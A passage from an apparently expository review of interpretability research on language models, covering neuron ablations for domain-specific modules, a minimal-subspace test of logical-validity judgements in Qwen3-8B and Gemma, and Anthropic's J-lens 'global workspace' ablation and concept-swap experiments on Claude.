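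The severe effect may also reflect general damage to the model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that selecting units by differences in activation tends to find the few very large coordinates that can severely damage a model when set to zero. A random control would rarely include these coordinates, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. This objection is plausible but not decisive, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a statistic that divides each difference by its variability, so a large value alone would not put a unit at the top. Repeating the ablation without the largest coordinates, or with averages in place of zeros, would help show whether they explain the effect.

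A follow-up study by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, found less support for the reasoning localizers. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units that the localizers ranked highest, the 1% ranked lowest, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws per model. Zeroing the highest-ranked units did not hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the lowest-ranked or random units. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the lowest-ranked units hurt performance the most.

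Jamaa and colleagues also found that, on all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating units from the arithmetic localizer lowered scores more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localizer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the two abilities relied on separate modules. They suggest that the localizers may be too narrow, since the arithmetic one uses only addition and subtraction. Activity may also be a poor guide to function. A localizer selects units that respond more in one condition, whether or not the response influences the answer, while attribution patching also accounts for that influence.

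The same caution applies to *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026). It reports 586 units that respond more to mathematics questions than to questions about stories, and 598 that respond to theory-of-mind stories, though less selectively. These units emerged in a model trained to place similar units close together. As Han and colleagues point out, the study did not test what happens when the units are removed or how much the two sets overlap.

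### Distinct neurons and separate modules

In neuropsychology, a module is a component that performs one function and works largely independently of the rest of the system. If each domain had such a module, its tasks should share most of their important neurons. Instead, tasks in the same domain have an overlap of 12.9%, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set. For sets of equal size, this means each shares only about 23% of its neurons with the other, or about 300 of 1,311. Tasks from different domains have an overlap of 3.0%, so they share about 6% of their neurons, or 76. Two random sets in the smallest model would share one or two.

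Tasks within a domain rely mostly on different neurons, and tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than random selection would produce. Random selection is a weak baseline, because the important neurons are concentrated in the same layers. Han and colleagues describe the result as a modular architecture. A more cautious description is that the model specialises by degrees, with similar tasks sharing more neurons than dissimilar ones.

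The domains also look less separate when more neurons are counted as important. Overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, 2.1 times for the top 1%, and 1.4 times for the top 5%. Replacing larger sets did more damage, but the damage was also less specific to a domain. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them.

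This may help reconcile Han and colleagues' results with the more sceptical results of Hanna and colleagues, who looked for circuits instead of individual neurons. A circuit is a small set of connections that can perform a task when everything outside it receives values from a different prompt. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and required each circuit to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They used five tasks that tested language form, such as grammar, and five that tested what they call functional abilities, such as recalling a capital city, keeping track of objects or comparing years.

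The circuits contained between 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's connections on average, depending on the task. The median overlap was 0.15 between two language-form tasks and 0.11 between a language-form task and a functional one. The ratio, about 1.4, is similar to what Han and colleagues found with the top 5% of neurons. Connections and neurons aren't directly comparable, and the tasks and models also differ, but the two studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions do.

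Hanna and colleagues found a clearer separation when they tested what the circuits could do. Circuits for language-form tasks performed other language-form tasks better than functional tasks, and functional circuits showed the reverse. Two circuits can therefore have similar abilities without sharing many connections, so counting shared connections can miss the similarity. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) also describes an intermediate organisation, with distinct clusters of components that have different patterns of skills but lack the highly localised specialisation of some brains.

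Han and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the resemblance to human brains. Neurons use a lot of energy, which might favour brains that activate only a few of them for each task. Language models aren't trained under this energy constraint, so the researchers suggest that specialisation arises for another reason, such as preventing different computations from interfering with one another. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. The resemblance could also come from training on human writing, which may already reflect how people divide up these subjects. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in brain scanners, so the researchers had to assign them to brain networks based on what each network is thought to do.

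Han and colleagues' results are much better evidence against general damage than a single fall in reasoning scores would be, since the same procedure harms different abilities depending on which neurons it targets. The results don't show that any of the four small sets of neurons could perform its domain's tasks alone, because the researchers left the rest of the model running when they replaced or silenced each set. Testing that requires the reverse experiment, retention, which keeps the set and removes the rest.

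## Keeping only a subspace: sufficiency and the logic experiments

A part of a model is sufficient for a task if the model can still do the task when researchers keep that part and remove everything else. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose parts A and B both carry the answer to a question, and later layers can read it from either one. The model answers correctly when researchers keep only A, but it also answers correctly when they remove A, because B still carries the answer. A part can also be necessary without being sufficient. If A carries one of the numbers in an addition problem and B carries the other, the model gets the sum wrong whether researchers remove A or keep only A.

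Both mismatches occur in practice. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) maps the connections that four small language models use to track whether a noun refers to something alive. The sets of connections that could do this alone were often large, yet removing only the 20 most important left less than a tenth of the original behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours have redundant pathways.

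Sufficiency also depends on what researchers measure. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes small networks that had to track a location and stop for a reward. The four directions with the most variance were enough to track the location, but the networks performed worse with only those four and needed 15 to succeed more than 99% of the time. Holding the sixth direction fixed, which accounted for 4.1% of the variance, reduced success on trials without a cue by 93%.

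### The search for a minimal viable subspace

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested both properties on the same subspace. Their method, the minimal viable subspace (MVS) search, looks for the lowest-rank subspace at a given layer that preserves a model's answers when everything outside it is gone. For one layer and one rank k, it has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on logic problems and record the probabilities it gives to possible answers.
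2. Choose k random starting directions from within the 2,048 directions along which the layer's activations vary most.
3. Keep only the subspace these directions span, replace the rest of each activation with an average over neutral text, and let the later layers run normally.
4. Measure how far the new probabilities are from the recorded ones.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and repeat from step 3.

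The loss in step 4 is a KL divergence, averaged over the prompts x:

loss(U) = average of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_U(· | x) )

Here p is the intact model's distribution over next tokens, and p_U is the distribution when only the subspace U remains. If the intact model gives 99% to "1" and 1% to "2", and the edited model gives 90% and 10%, the loss on that prompt is about 0.07. If the edited model gives 50% to each, the loss is about 0.64. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the search favors subspaces that reproduce the intact model's predictions, whether right or wrong.

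Kean and Boix-Adsera then measure accuracy on new problems and convert it into a recovery score, the share of the model's margin above guessing that remains after the edit. They repeat the search across ranks and layers. The MVS for a chosen recovery level is the lowest-rank subspace they find that reaches that level. The true minimum rank could be lower because gradient descent can miss solutions, as it did at several Qwen3-8B layers with very large coordinates.

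Searching for the lowest rank matters because adding an irrelevant direction to a successful subspace might not change its necessity or sufficiency scores. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) treats minimality, the absence of irrelevant parts, as independent of both properties.

In the last step, they ablate the same U without searching for a new subspace. They did not train U to cause damage when removed, so the ablation is a more independent test than if they had searched for the directions whose removal does the most damage.

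### Four kinds of argument

The task has 10,720 items, each a short argument with a conditional rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model has to answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. The arguments take four forms, shown here with the rule "If the cube is little, then it is yellow".

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The cube is little | It is yellow | Yes |
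| Denying the antecedent | The cube is not little | It is not yellow | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The cube is yellow | It is little | No |
| Modus tollens | The cube is not yellow | It is not little | Yes |

The rule is phrased in 14 ways, such as "All trains are clean" and "Being little guarantees that the cube is yellow". Some rules contain a negation, so the word "not" doesn't reveal the answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained the subspaces on arguments made of English words and kept three phrasings out of training. Two of these ("Suppose that if…" and "Whenever…") are close to training phrasings. The third describes one set as a subset of another or as sharing no members with it, which is a harder test of whether the subspace works beyond familiar wording. They also tested arguments built from made-up words.

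Arguments about little yellow cubes have another advantage, because a model's beliefs can interfere with its logic. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B on arguments about familiar animals. Without written reasoning, the model recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false conclusion. A model has no strong beliefs about whether a given cube is yellow, so this problem should be much smaller here.

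The control tasks cover several other abilities:

- **Factual knowledge:** questions from 59 sources, mostly the subjects of the MMLU benchmark, each with two possible answers.
- **Working memory:** choosing which of two words appeared in a list of 8 or 48.
- **Cognitive control:** a text version of the Stroop test, in which the model reads that the word "RED" is printed in some colour and has to name the colour of the ink. A second task asks for the odd one out among three digits.
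- **Arithmetic:** one-digit multiplication.
- **Language:** telling English sentences from strings of made-up words.
- **Pattern completion and multi-step deduction:** number puzzles, and PrOntoQA, which has chains of rules about invented categories.

They also compared the models' predictions on a Wikipedia passage before and after each edit.

### Two directions out of 4,096

The clearest results come from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The accuracies below are averages over the two models.

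| Test | Intact | Logic subspace removed | Only logic subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in English words | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Made-up words and new phrasings | 0.97 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.96 |
| Knowledge, memory, control and arithmetic | – | Almost unchanged | At or below chance |
| Text prediction | – | Almost unchanged | Severely disrupted |

In the first row, ablation leaves a recovery score of only (0.51 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50), or about 2%. General damage is a poor explanation for this, because the edit removes only one or two directions and the models predict ordinary text almost as well as before. Answers other than 1 or 2 count as wrong, so accuracy near 50% means the models still answered 1 or 2 and had lost only the ability to choose the right one.

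In the retention experiment, Kean and Boix-Adsera edited every token position, so from layer 22 onward Qwen had only two prompt-dependent numbers per token instead of 4,096. For a 60-token prompt, that is 120 numbers instead of 245,760. These were enough for the later layers to give almost every answer correctly.

Under retention, the failure of the control tasks is much less informative than the survival of the logic task, whereas under ablation the informative result is the task that fails. Overwriting 4,094 dimensions should ruin nearly everything a model can do, and the search optimized U only to preserve the answers to logic problems. Scores below chance also mean that the models often failed to answer in the required form.

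The two interventions meet the formal definition of a double dissociation. If A is the logic subspace and B is everything outside it, removing A harms logic more than removing B does, and removing B harms the controls more than removing A does. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both results. But B is nearly the entire activation, so this doesn't show that the model has a separate part for memory or arithmetic. The same pattern would appear if A held only the answer to the logic problem and B held everything else.

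Passing both tests makes simple redundancy unlikely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a sufficient component need not be necessary or unique, because other pathways may be equally sufficient. But ablating the subspace reduced Qwen's accuracy to chance, which should not have happened if layer 22 held a second, separate copy of the answer that later layers could use.

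### An unused route that passes both tests

In principle, a subspace can pass both tests even if the model doesn't normally use it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which a direction mixes two components. The first correlates with a concept but has no effect on the output. The second is normally inactive but would affect the output if activated. Moving along the mixed direction passes a signal from the first component to the second and changes the answer by a route the intact model never uses.

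Suppose p is the ignored component and q the inactive one. The activation along p and q is (1, 0) on a valid argument and (−1, 0) on an invalid one. The mixed direction is (1, 1)/√2. Keeping only this direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), so q now indicates the right answer. Removing it instead gives (0.5, −0.5), so q indicates the wrong answer. The direction therefore looks sufficient, and removing it can harm performance, even though the model normally reaches its answer by another route.

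This probably isn't what happened in the logic experiments. After ablation, the false signal from q would compete with the true one from the normal route. If the false signal were stronger, the model would score far below 50%. If it were weaker, accuracy would stay high. Scores near 50% would require the two signals to nearly cancel, and it would be a coincidence if that happened in both models and on all three sets of arguments.

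### The answer-label test

Because the logic task and most of the controls use the answers 1 and 2, a subspace could preserve the ability to produce these labels instead of the ability to judge arguments. To check this, Kean and Boix-Adsera asked the same MMLU questions with the answers 1 and 2 and with the answers A and B. The intact models do about equally well on both. Qwen scores 80.5% with numbers and 79.9% with letters, and Gemma scores 85.1% and 85.7%.

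In the last evaluated layer of Qwen, removing the rank-2 logic subspace reduced accuracy on the numbered version to 0%. Guessing between 1 and 2 would have given about 50%, so the model had apparently lost the ability to produce these labels. The lettered version was unaffected. At this depth, the "logic" subspace was a channel for outputting 1 or 2. In Gemma's last evaluated layer, accuracy fell on both formats, and the contrast between them was weaker. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma may have a more abstract output channel that several formats share.

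The same search produced both the layer-22 subspace and this late one. The search selects whatever preserves the answers to logic problems, and near the output that is the label. Without the lettered questions, someone could have described the late subspace as a logic module that also matters for factual knowledge.

The results at other depths suggest that Qwen's logic answers gradually move into a shared channel.

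| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Result |
|---|---|
| 21 | Probes can read the validity of an argument almost perfectly |
| 22 | Removing the logic subspace harms logic but not MMLU with answers 1 and 2 |
| 26 | Keeping only the logic subspace starts to preserve the sentence task |
| 30 | Keeping only the logic subspace starts to preserve the memory task |
| Last evaluated | Removing the logic subspace ruins MMLU with 1 and 2, but not with A and B |

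Results from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, are consistent with this. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applied the model's output weights to the activations at each of its 36 layers to see which option ranked highest at that depth. On commonsense questions, accuracy jumped from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25. The jump came at the same layer whether the labels were letters or numbers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traced the choice of an answer symbol to attention in a few middle layers and found that later layers raise that symbol's probability. Qwen3-8B also has 36 layers. If it selects a label at a similar depth, its layer-22 subspace acts before that point.

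So the label test largely rules out the layer-22 subspace being a general channel for the answers 1 and 2. The subspace could still carry a more abstract signal meaning "valid" or "invalid", which later layers turn into a label. Reversing the instructions, so that 2 means valid, without retraining the subspace could test for such a signal. If ablation still reduced accuracy to chance, the subspace would be tied to validity and not to a particular digit. Retention might well fail this test even if the subspace does encode validity. The neutral average contains no information about the instructions, so information about the reversal could reach the later layers only through the retained coordinates.

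### Controls that don't settle much

Some of the control tasks were too hard for Qwen to be informative. On pattern completion, for example, it barely beats guessing, although Gemma's 69% leaves a little more room for a drop. Kean and Boix-Adsera also left out two-digit multiplication, on which Qwen scores 50%, and call that score equally uninterpretable. That seems too strict. The model has to write the product itself, so guessing would almost never succeed, and a drop from 50% would be easy to see. Two-digit multiplication would have been a useful control, because one-digit products such as 4 × 9 probably need more memory than calculation.

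Accuracy on several of the other controls starts at 100%, which can hide moderate damage if the model answers with a wide margin. The MMLU average can also hide such damage. Three of its 59 sources test logic, and Kean and Boix-Adsera kept them out of training because they are the strongest tests of whether the subspace matters for other logic problems. If ablation lowered accuracy on each of the three by 30 points and didn't change the rest, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

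PrOntoQA is an exception to the general pattern. A problem might state that all blints are snicks, that all snicks are cumps and that Hannah is a blint, add some irrelevant rules, and ask whether Hannah is a cump. Accuracy falls both when the logic subspace is removed and when only that subspace is kept. Multi-step deduction therefore seems to need something inside the subspace and something outside it. The subspace could contain a core logic component that relies on activity outside it to find the relevant rules, or a signal for "this follows" that the model uses only after doing the deduction elsewhere.

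Kean and Boix-Adsera report no results for random subspaces of the same rank, either for ablation or for retention. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), such a control undercut the finding, because random perturbations had effects comparable to those of a supposed reasoning direction. In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, the control supported the finding. The success rate on new tasks was 27% to 46% after removing the directions for basic movements, and 57% to 61% after removing random directions.

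The lack of a random-subspace control matters less for the logic experiments than it might seem. Removing a random rank-2 subspace would almost certainly have left accuracy unchanged, and keeping only that subspace would almost certainly have failed, because it holds so little of any activation. The comparison would have been so easy to pass that we would have learned little from it about what the logic subspace does.

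A subspace that the same method had found for a different task would be a much better control. If removing the best rank-2 subspace for word recall at layer 22 harmed word recall but not logic, the two abilities would depend on different subspaces at that layer. If it harmed both, the method might just find directions that many tasks depend on. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B examples of a relation between pairs of words, made the examples inconsistent, and then restored part of the original activation. Restoring a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring everything except that subspace recovered none. Random subspaces and subspaces from other tasks, matched in rank, had little effect. They caution that even these results don't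 show that the full circuit is low-dimensional.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained two subspaces together in small recurrent networks that had learned several cognitive tasks. Each subspace had to hold enough information for one of two tasks. They then removed each subspace in turn and scored the results with an index that rises with harm to the intended task and falls with harm to the other. In networks with one type of neuron, choosing individual neurons for each task gave a score of 0.00. Allowing any perpendicular subspaces raised it to 0.37, and allowing subspaces that were not perpendicular raised it to 0.47. Abilities can therefore be separable in subspaces when no single neuron specialises in either. Training a similar pair of subspaces for logic and memory would test the claim about language models more directly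 than using one subspace and its complement.

### Computing a verdict or carrying it

Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that the models have a core machinery for logic that researchers can localise, similar to a network for abstract formal reasoning in the human brain. A subspace of the residual stream only carries results between the attention heads and MLPs that do the computing, so it isn't literally machinery. Keeping only a subspace at layer 22 also leaves the earlier layers untouched, so they can do any amount of work with the model's full resources. The experiment shows that almost everything the later layers need for this task passes through one or two directions. Those directions could carry an intermediate stage of the inference or just its result.

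A direction that only carries a model's answer can pass both the necessity and sufficiency tests, even though it plays no part in working out that answer. Just before the output, a model's choice between "1" and "2" depends on a single direction, the one that raises the score of one label relative to the other. Removing this direction destroys the choice for every question with these two answers, and keeping only this direction preserves it. The direction is therefore necessary and sufficient for choosing the answer, whether the question is about logic, geography or anything else.

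We can use the four argument forms to describe the inference more precisely. Let a be +1 if the fact is about the "if" part of the rule and −1 if it is about the "then" part. Let b be +1 if the fact affirms that part and −1 if it denies it.

| Form | a | b | a × b | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Affirming the consequent | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |
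| Modus tollens | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |

An argument is valid exactly when a × b is +1, and no weighted sum of a and b can replace this product. Suppose a score wa + vb + c were positive for every valid argument and negative for every invalid one. The scores for the two valid forms add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive, but the scores for the two invalid forms also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. The model therefore has to combine the two features nonlinearly, and this combination is the central step in the inference.

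A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can't compute validity from a and b alone. If it predicts validity almost perfectly, an earlier layer has very likely already combined them. In Qwen, probes reach this accuracy by layer 21, one layer before the subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera highlight. In their plot of the activations inside that subspace, a straight line could separate valid arguments from invalid ones. So in Qwen, the subspace probably carries a result that the model has already computed.

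The results for Gemma are less clear. Keeping only a rank-1 subspace (a single direction) at layer 21 preserves almost all of its accuracy, but its probes become nearly perfect only by layer 24, and a plot of its logic subspace shows clusters for the different argument forms. The later layers may still be combining information from different tokens, or turning a pattern that a linear probe can't decode into a clear answer. The more accurate the probe already is at layer 21, the less of this remains for the later layers to do.

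Bertolazzi and colleagues provide separate evidence for a verdict direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, they took the average activation for arguments the model judged valid, subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, and added or subtracted this difference on new arguments. Doing so flipped nearly all judgements when applied in late layers and almost none in early ones. The direction therefore looks more like a representation of the model's conclusion than of information used to reach it.

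They also found that the direction for "valid" resembles the one for "true", with an average cosine between 0.53 and 0.64 across two models and two kinds of prompt. Adding the "true" direction could even change a model's judgments of validity. This matters for the logic experiments because none of the control tasks consists of factual statements that the model has to judge true or false. In MMLU, the model chooses between two answers. In PrOntoQA, it does answer true or false, and this is the test outside the main task that ablation clearly harmed. Part of the logic subspace could therefore be a general signal that a statement holds. If a similar overlap exists in Qwen3-8B, removing the "valid" direction would also remove between 28% and 41% of the signal along the "true" direction (the squares of 0.53 and 0.64). The model might still judge obvious facts correctly, but its accuracy on difficult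 ones should fall.

Generalisation to new words and phrasings doesn't help to choose between the two readings. A procedure for judging arguments should work regardless of their subject, but a verdict, once reached, is also independent of the subject. Even on the more modest reading, the experiment found that the models represent an argument's validity compactly, in a form that doesn't depend on the argument's wording and is largely separate from their answers to other questions.

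### How to tell them apart

Transplanting coordinates from one argument to another could show whether the subspace carries the verdict or only a feature used to compute it. Researchers could take an argument that denies the antecedent (a = +1, b = −1) and replace its coordinates in the subspace with those from an argument that affirms the consequent (a = −1, b = +1). Both arguments are invalid, so if the subspace carries the verdict, the model should still answer "invalid". If the subspace carries only a, the transplant changes a to −1 and leaves b at −1. That is the pattern of modus tollens, so the model should now answer "valid". If the subspace carries both features, researchers would first have to find a separate direction for each and transplant one at a time. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose a related comparison with distributed alignment search, a method that looks for subspaces corresponding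 to known logical variables.

Another approach is to work backwards from the verdict and find the components that produce it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for any direction that a probe can read. The method finds the layer at which the probe's score rises most steeply and traces the rise back to individual features. Researchers could apply it to validity in Qwen, then ablate the features that combine a and b. If probes could still read a and b afterwards but no longer validity, and accuracy fell to chance, that would be strong evidence that those features perform the inference.

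Palit and colleagues also show why probes should be paired with interventions. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that only the probe depended on lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that only the next token depended on changed the token every time and barely affected the probe's score. The ablation at layer 22 is valuable because it shows that Qwen's answers depend on this subspace, whereas the probes show only that validity is readable in the layer's activations.

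Kim, Valentino and Freitas, in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, report something closer to a mechanism. They studied syllogisms such as "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C", where B is the middle term that links the premises but doesn't appear in the conclusion. Using two kinds of intervention, they found a circuit that suppresses the middle term, and they describe it as both sufficient and necessary. Because they identify an operation and the components that perform it, other researchers can check each step. The logic subspace doesn't yet have an account of this kind.

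### From one inference to many

Even a complete explanation of how the model judges these arguments would cover only a small part of what people usually mean by reasoning. The model is given a conclusion and has to say whether it follows. To solve a mathematics problem, it has to produce conclusions itself and carry their content into later steps. In the logic task, that would mean passing on "Hannah is a snick" and not just "valid". One or two directions might be enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but they are unlikely to be enough for the many different intermediate results that a long problem can require.

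A longer problem also requires the model to choose among rules, remember earlier results and decide when to stop, whereas each short argument contains only one rule, which is always relevant. A model could handle the short arguments perfectly and still fail at a proof because it picked the wrong premise at a later step. A model might also fail on the short arguments but succeed at proofs, since writing out its reasoning could let it avoid relying on a compressed verdict within a single pass.

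PrOntoQA can be used to examine the transition from one inference step to several, because its true statements require one to three steps. A one-step problem is very close to modus ponens, with some irrelevant rules added. If keeping only the logic subspace preserved accuracy on these problems but not on longer ones, the model would need other directions to chain its inferences. If accuracy fell on the one-step problems too, the model would need something outside the subspace even to find the relevant rule. Without ablation, Qwen's accuracy is 74%, which leaves limited room for this comparison, but Gemma's 99% should be high enough.

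## Suppressing a shared workspace and swapping its contents

A model that answers a multi-step question in one pass must store its intermediate results somewhere. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, for example, it may first have to represent France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a set of directions that seems to hold many such results. They called it the J-space and compared it to a global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe shares information among specialised processes in the human brain.

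Anthropic published three invited responses from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The commentators describe the main experiments on Claude, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also tried to reproduce the results on an open model.

### Directions for words the model may say

In its last step, a model takes the dot product of the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. If u is the vector for "France", a larger dot product with u makes "France" a more likely next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies this step to an earlier layer's activations, as if the model stopped there. It works badly if the earlier layer represents France along a different direction.

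The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. For each layer it uses a matrix J that approximates how a small change in that layer's activations changes the final ones. As *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains, J is an average over many prompts and token positions. The J-lens direction for a word is then

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, u is (1, 0), and J turns a change of (a, b) into (2b, a). Then Jᵀu is (0, 2), so d is (0, 1). The logit lens would measure "France" along the first coordinate, but at this layer increasing the second coordinate raises the word's final score.

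The average also covers later tokens, so a J-lens direction marks a word the model is disposed to output at some point, not necessarily next. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, attributes most of the method's advantage over the logit lens to this inclusion of later tokens.

A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens directions could produce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only sparse combinations, which use a few words at a time. To find the part of an activation that lies in the J-space, researchers pick the word direction that best matches the activation, subtract that word's contribution, and repeat with the remainder. This part accounts for less than 10% of the variance at any layer, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache,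 2026).

To ablate the contents of the J-space, an experimenter has to choose new directions for every token and layer, depending on which words are active there. This is because the J-space isn't a subspace in the usual sense, and no single matrix U describes it.

### Removing the leading contents

Dehaene and Naccache report that a massive ablation of the strongest J-space contents selectively impaired tasks that require flexible reasoning and left most of the model's basic abilities intact. The commentaries leave out how many directions the researchers removed, at which layers and tokens, what they removed as a control, and how far each score fell. Without these details, we can't tell whether the spared tasks were easier or whether a matched control would have done similar harm.

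The choice of control is especially important here because the J-lens selects directions that strongly affect the model's output. In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that we should expect such directions to have large effects inside the model too, even if they have little else in common. Removing random directions would therefore be a weak comparison.

If the ablation only caused general damage, we might expect it to disrupt ordinary text most, because the ablated directions were chosen for their effect on words. Most basic abilities survived, which counts against this explanation, although the ablation did disrupt the text Claude produced when asked to talk to itself with no other task.

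Dehaene and Naccache also describe two smaller experiments. In one, the first word of a sequence determined the last (whenever "violin" came first, "river" came last), with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. General damage could also explain this, because predicting across a longer gap is probably harder.

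The second experiment is more informative. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The researchers asked it to name either the implied country or a different one, and ablated the J-lens direction for "France" in either the early or late layers of the workspace. Late ablation made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Early ablation barely affected Claude's answers when it was asked to name the implied country, but when it was asked to name a different one, it said "France" about five times as often.

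Early ablation therefore hurt avoidance and spared naming, while late ablation hurt naming and, if anything, helped avoidance. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both results. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model needs the early representation to suppress the obvious answer, whereas the late one carries an intention to say the word. Because both ablations target the same concept, the double dissociation is between depths, not between two abilities with separate modules.

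### What a swap can add

General damage can explain why a model makes errors, but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. If a model uses its internal representation of France to find the capital, replacing that representation with Japan's should change the answer to Tokyo. A damaged model that guessed at random among 50 capitals would say "Tokyo" only 2% of the time.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, give a formula for such a swap:

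h − (h·d₁)d₁ + s|h·d₁|d₂

Here d₁ is the direction for the old word, d₂ is the direction for the new one, and s is the strength of the replacement. The activation (4, 3, 1) has a component of 4.8 along d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If d₂ is (0, 0, 1) and s is 1, the swap removes this component and adds 4.8 along d₂, which gives (1.12, −0.84, 5.8). The activation moves by 6.8, compared with 4.8 for zero ablation, so the swap disturbs the network more, but it has the advantage of testing a more specific prediction.

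Dehaene and Naccache describe an example in which Claude reads a Spanish passage and the J-space contains "Spanish". When "Spanish" is replaced with "French", Claude answers "French" when asked what language the passage is in. It also gives "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But if it continues the passage, it still writes in Spanish.

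The first of these answers is weak evidence, because a J-lens direction by definition makes the model more likely to say the corresponding word. The other two are stronger evidence, because the same edit led to a different correct inference for each question. Claude also kept writing in Spanish, which suggests that it uses other information to choose the language of its next word. This also makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the three changed answers.

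*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar contrast between direct and inferred answers in models that process images. Swaps redirected nearly every answer when the question asked for the concept itself. When the answer was something associated with the concept, success depended much more on which set of directions the experimenters used.

### An intermediate step or a shared direction

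Even if the model gives the right new answer after a swap, that doesn't prove it reasoned in two steps. Nanda describes another explanation for two-step factual recall, in which the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap because both contain a general "Frenchness". The model could work out from champagne that the answer is something French, work out separately that the question asks for a capital, and add the two together without looking up the capital of France.

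A small example shows how a swap could succeed in such a model. Suppose it represents each word with four coordinates:

| Word | French | Japanese | Capital | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the champagne question, the model adds "French" and "capital" to get (1, 0, 1, 0). The dot products with the rows of the table give Paris a score of 2 and Tokyo 1. Swapping France for Japan at strength 2 changes the activation to (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5). Tokyo now scores 2 and Paris 1.5, so the model answers Tokyo, as we would expect if it reasoned in two steps.

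Swapping the answers directly can distinguish the two explanations. In the example, swapping Paris for Tokyo works even better than swapping the countries, putting Tokyo ahead by 2 to 1 at a strength of only 1. If the model instead represents France first and finds Paris later, some layers should represent France but not Paris. At those layers, swapping France for Japan should work, while swapping Paris for Tokyo should do very little.

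According to Nanda, Anthropic's researchers found this second pattern in the middle layers of Claude, where swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective than swapping the answer. Nanda therefore considers the shared-direction explanation unlikely in those layers.

Other experiments are hard to explain with shared directions because the intermediate and the answer have no common topic. Butlin and colleagues report that replacing "ant" with "spider" changed the answer to a question about leg count from 6 to 8. In another experiment, Claude had to repeat or switch an earlier choice between A and B, depending on how well that choice had turned out. The decision to repeat or switch was already present at the full stop at the end of the user's message, and editing it changed the later choice. "Switch" should lead to A in some cases and B in others, so it can't just share a direction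 with one of the letters. Nanda found no good alternative explanation for this result.

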